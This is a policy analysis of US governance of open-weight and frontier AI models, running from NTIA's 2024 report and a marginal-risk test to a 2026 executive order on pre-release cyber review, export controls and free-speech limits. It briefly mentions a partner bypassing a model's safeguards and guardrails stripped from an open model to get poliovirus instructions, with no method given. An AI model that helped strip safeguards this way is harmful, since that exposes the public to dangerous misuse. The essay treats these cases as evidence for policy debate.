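Biden also asked for a report on models whose weights anyone could obtain. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, invited public comments in February 2024 and received 332. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, compared three approaches. The government could restrict the weights, accept or promote openness, or keep evaluating the risks while building the expertise to respond to them.

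NTIA chose continued evaluation because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open model weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to support research, require audits and disclosures where appropriate, and then compare the results with thresholds. If the risks increased, officials could restrict access to models or take other precautions.

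The measurements NTIA wanted included the lag between when a new ability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. The lag gives officials some warning, because they can see what the closed model does and decide on a policy before an open model catches up. However, NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Monitoring is therefore useful only if the government can act before the lag ends.

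### The marginal-risk test

NTIA focused on the marginal risk of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues had published a six-step test for that risk five months earlier, which they applied to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

| Step | What the reviewer asks | Vulnerability detection, as assessed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Individual hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws to exploit |
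| 2. Existing risk | What can they already do without open models? | Attackers already had automated tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people? | Organisations use several layers of security, search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders to report them |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | The researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one, and a closed model's operator would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
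| 5. Ease of defence | Can people defend against the added risk? | Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | The assessment assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and do not lose ground as models improve |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but high for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused clear harm, because a non-expert could use a fine-tuned copy to make such images of a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody could stop the models from spreading.

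The researchers also used the test to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they could not show that open weights had increased it.

The test does not determine whether a model should be released. It leaves out the benefits of release and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. It covers only deliberate misuse, so a hospital model that leaked patients' records could pass all six steps.

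### Draft guidance for developers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published NIST AI 800-1, a draft of voluntary guidance, in July 2024. It recommends that developers predict before training how people might misuse a model and decide how much risk they will accept. They should then measure the risk and release the model only if they have reduced it to that level. Developers considering open weights should take into account that they could not withdraw the weights after release. NIST's revised draft of January 2025 put more emphasis on marginal risk.

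### From monitoring to promotion

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. According to a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department's export office judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

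President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It encouraged open-source and open-weight models, left release decisions to developers, and called open models valuable for start-ups, academic research and American influence abroad. In August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But NTIA had advised against restrictions by then. The main change was that the government now promoted open weights instead of just tolerating them.

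### Review before release

The policy on closed models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and may help it choose those partners. The order describes this process as voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models.

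Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) describes the dispute in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The administration said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. There is too little public evidence to settle this marginal-risk argument. Commerce later eased the block.

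OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 but then, at the government's request, gave only a small group access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only after what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the government treated the two companies that summer, though no published rule sets out what a developer must do to get approval.

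### Whether the review reaches public research

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three unnamed people said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Hess (2026) describes the exemption in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* as covering models made by American companies. Xinhua (2026), citing American media, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that exempt models might still face review if their abilities improved sharply.

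These reports rely on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check them against the framework's text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to companies, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. These developers may later have to follow rules they had little chance to comment on.

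The executive order does not mention universities, national laboratories or open weights. The voluntary review is open to "AI developers", which could include universities, and officials may also share their assessments of models with researchers. The cyber threshold would probably exclude academic language models such as Apertus, which are well behind the leading companies' models. A national laboratory with a more capable model could ask for an assessment, but the order does not require it to. The Department of Energy could set its own release rules for the laboratories it funds.

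The order also does not cover biological design. A genome model that cannot attack computers would fall outside the review, however useful it was for designing viruses. The life-science funding policy of July 2026 does not fill this gap, so Arc Institute could publish its next genome model without an outside test.

### Export control

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation. It used this kind of letter against Anthropic, as the Harvard Law Review explains.

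Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control rules, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. It is unsettled whether a person abroad who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted the existing law was enough.

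Open model weights cross borders, and nobody can recall them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, open weights have so far escaped licensing because published files are difficult to contain.

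Export controls on weights would create a particular problem for universities, which employ many foreign researchers. The regulations generally exclude published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a laboratory that posted its weights for everyone would probably be outside the rules. If the Commerce Department controlled such models, a more cautious laboratory that released its weights only to vetted users might need licences to give its own foreign students access. Any such control should exempt managed access within universities, or it will push universities towards open release.

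### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people publishing. The best-known precedent for software is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. In the 1990s, he wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission under the export rules. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that requiring government permission to publish them was unconstitutional.

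Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is disputed. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model and learn what its developers think. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict weights for what they do, regardless of what they express, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare article replies that language models are models of human expression and have a strong claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions much harder to defend. That argument seems weaker for a model that generates only DNA sequences.

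*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for court rulings. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must act within a short fixed period, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court decision. A secret framework with a classified threshold would have difficulty meeting these requirements if officials made it compulsory. Published criteria and a deadline would also help a university know when it could release its model.

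### Whether the 2024 conclusion still holds

The lag between open and closed models, which NTIA wanted to measure, is now short, at least for hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). With that lag, open models would match Mythos's April abilities between August and November, though the estimate does not prove that any particular model did so. NTIA's study took nine months from Biden's order to publication, so if officials had started a similar study when Mythos appeared, open models would probably have caught up before they finished.

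This changes several parts of the vulnerability example. In 2024 there was no evidence that open models helped attackers, and the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026 defenders had a lead of only a few months. The June order is meant to use that time by giving trusted partners early access and creating a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. A large bank might fix its systems within four months, but a rural hospital with one technician might not. The marginal risk of an open model now depends largely on how quickly organisations repair the flaws that closed models find.

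The evidence on biological weapons is less complete. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. After someone had removed the guardrails from an open Chinese model, Yoon asked it how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The test shows that guardrails give little protection in an open model, as NTIA had already recognised. It does not show that the answer would have worked or that it was more useful than published papers, so it does not establish a marginal risk by the standard of Kapoor and colleagues.

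NTIA's conclusion therefore still holds for most open models, including the academic language models described earlier. It is much weaker for an open model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best closed ones. The 2024 advice was to keep testing open models and to act if the risks grew, so it does not support exempting all of them from review.

### Foreign models and permanent releases

The strongest practical objection to restricting American open weights is that users can choose foreign ones. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This shows that developers are willing to switch, but not what a ban would do, because American open models were unrestricted at the time. A restriction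 might lead American laboratories to use Chinese models without depriving attackers of anything.

MacCarthy answers that the United States could also act against foreign models that failed a safety review. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can apply to the companies that provide these services. This would work best against very large models, which few people can run at home, and would do little about small models that fit on a laptop or files that people share directly. MacCarthy recognises that the United States would need other countries' cooperation, particularly China's.

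He also points out that the exemption is inconsistent. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. It makes little sense to review the closed version but exempt the open one, because Meta can switch off only the closed one.

Because releases are permanent, they also affect later decisions. Once an open model with a new dangerous ability is available, the next developer can truthfully say that a similar model adds little risk. The most important release to review is therefore the first to exceed what people can already download. A review limited to such models would not affect most universities, and it would not push users to foreign models, because no foreign open model would yet offer the same ability.

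An academic language model would rarely be the first of its kind in this sense, but an academic biology model might be. American rules could apply to many such models, since most of the largest ones in 2024 had an author in the United States. Federal funders could first ask grant-holders whether a comparable biology model is already public. If none is, they could require independent testing for up to 30 days before release, the period the June order allows for closed models.
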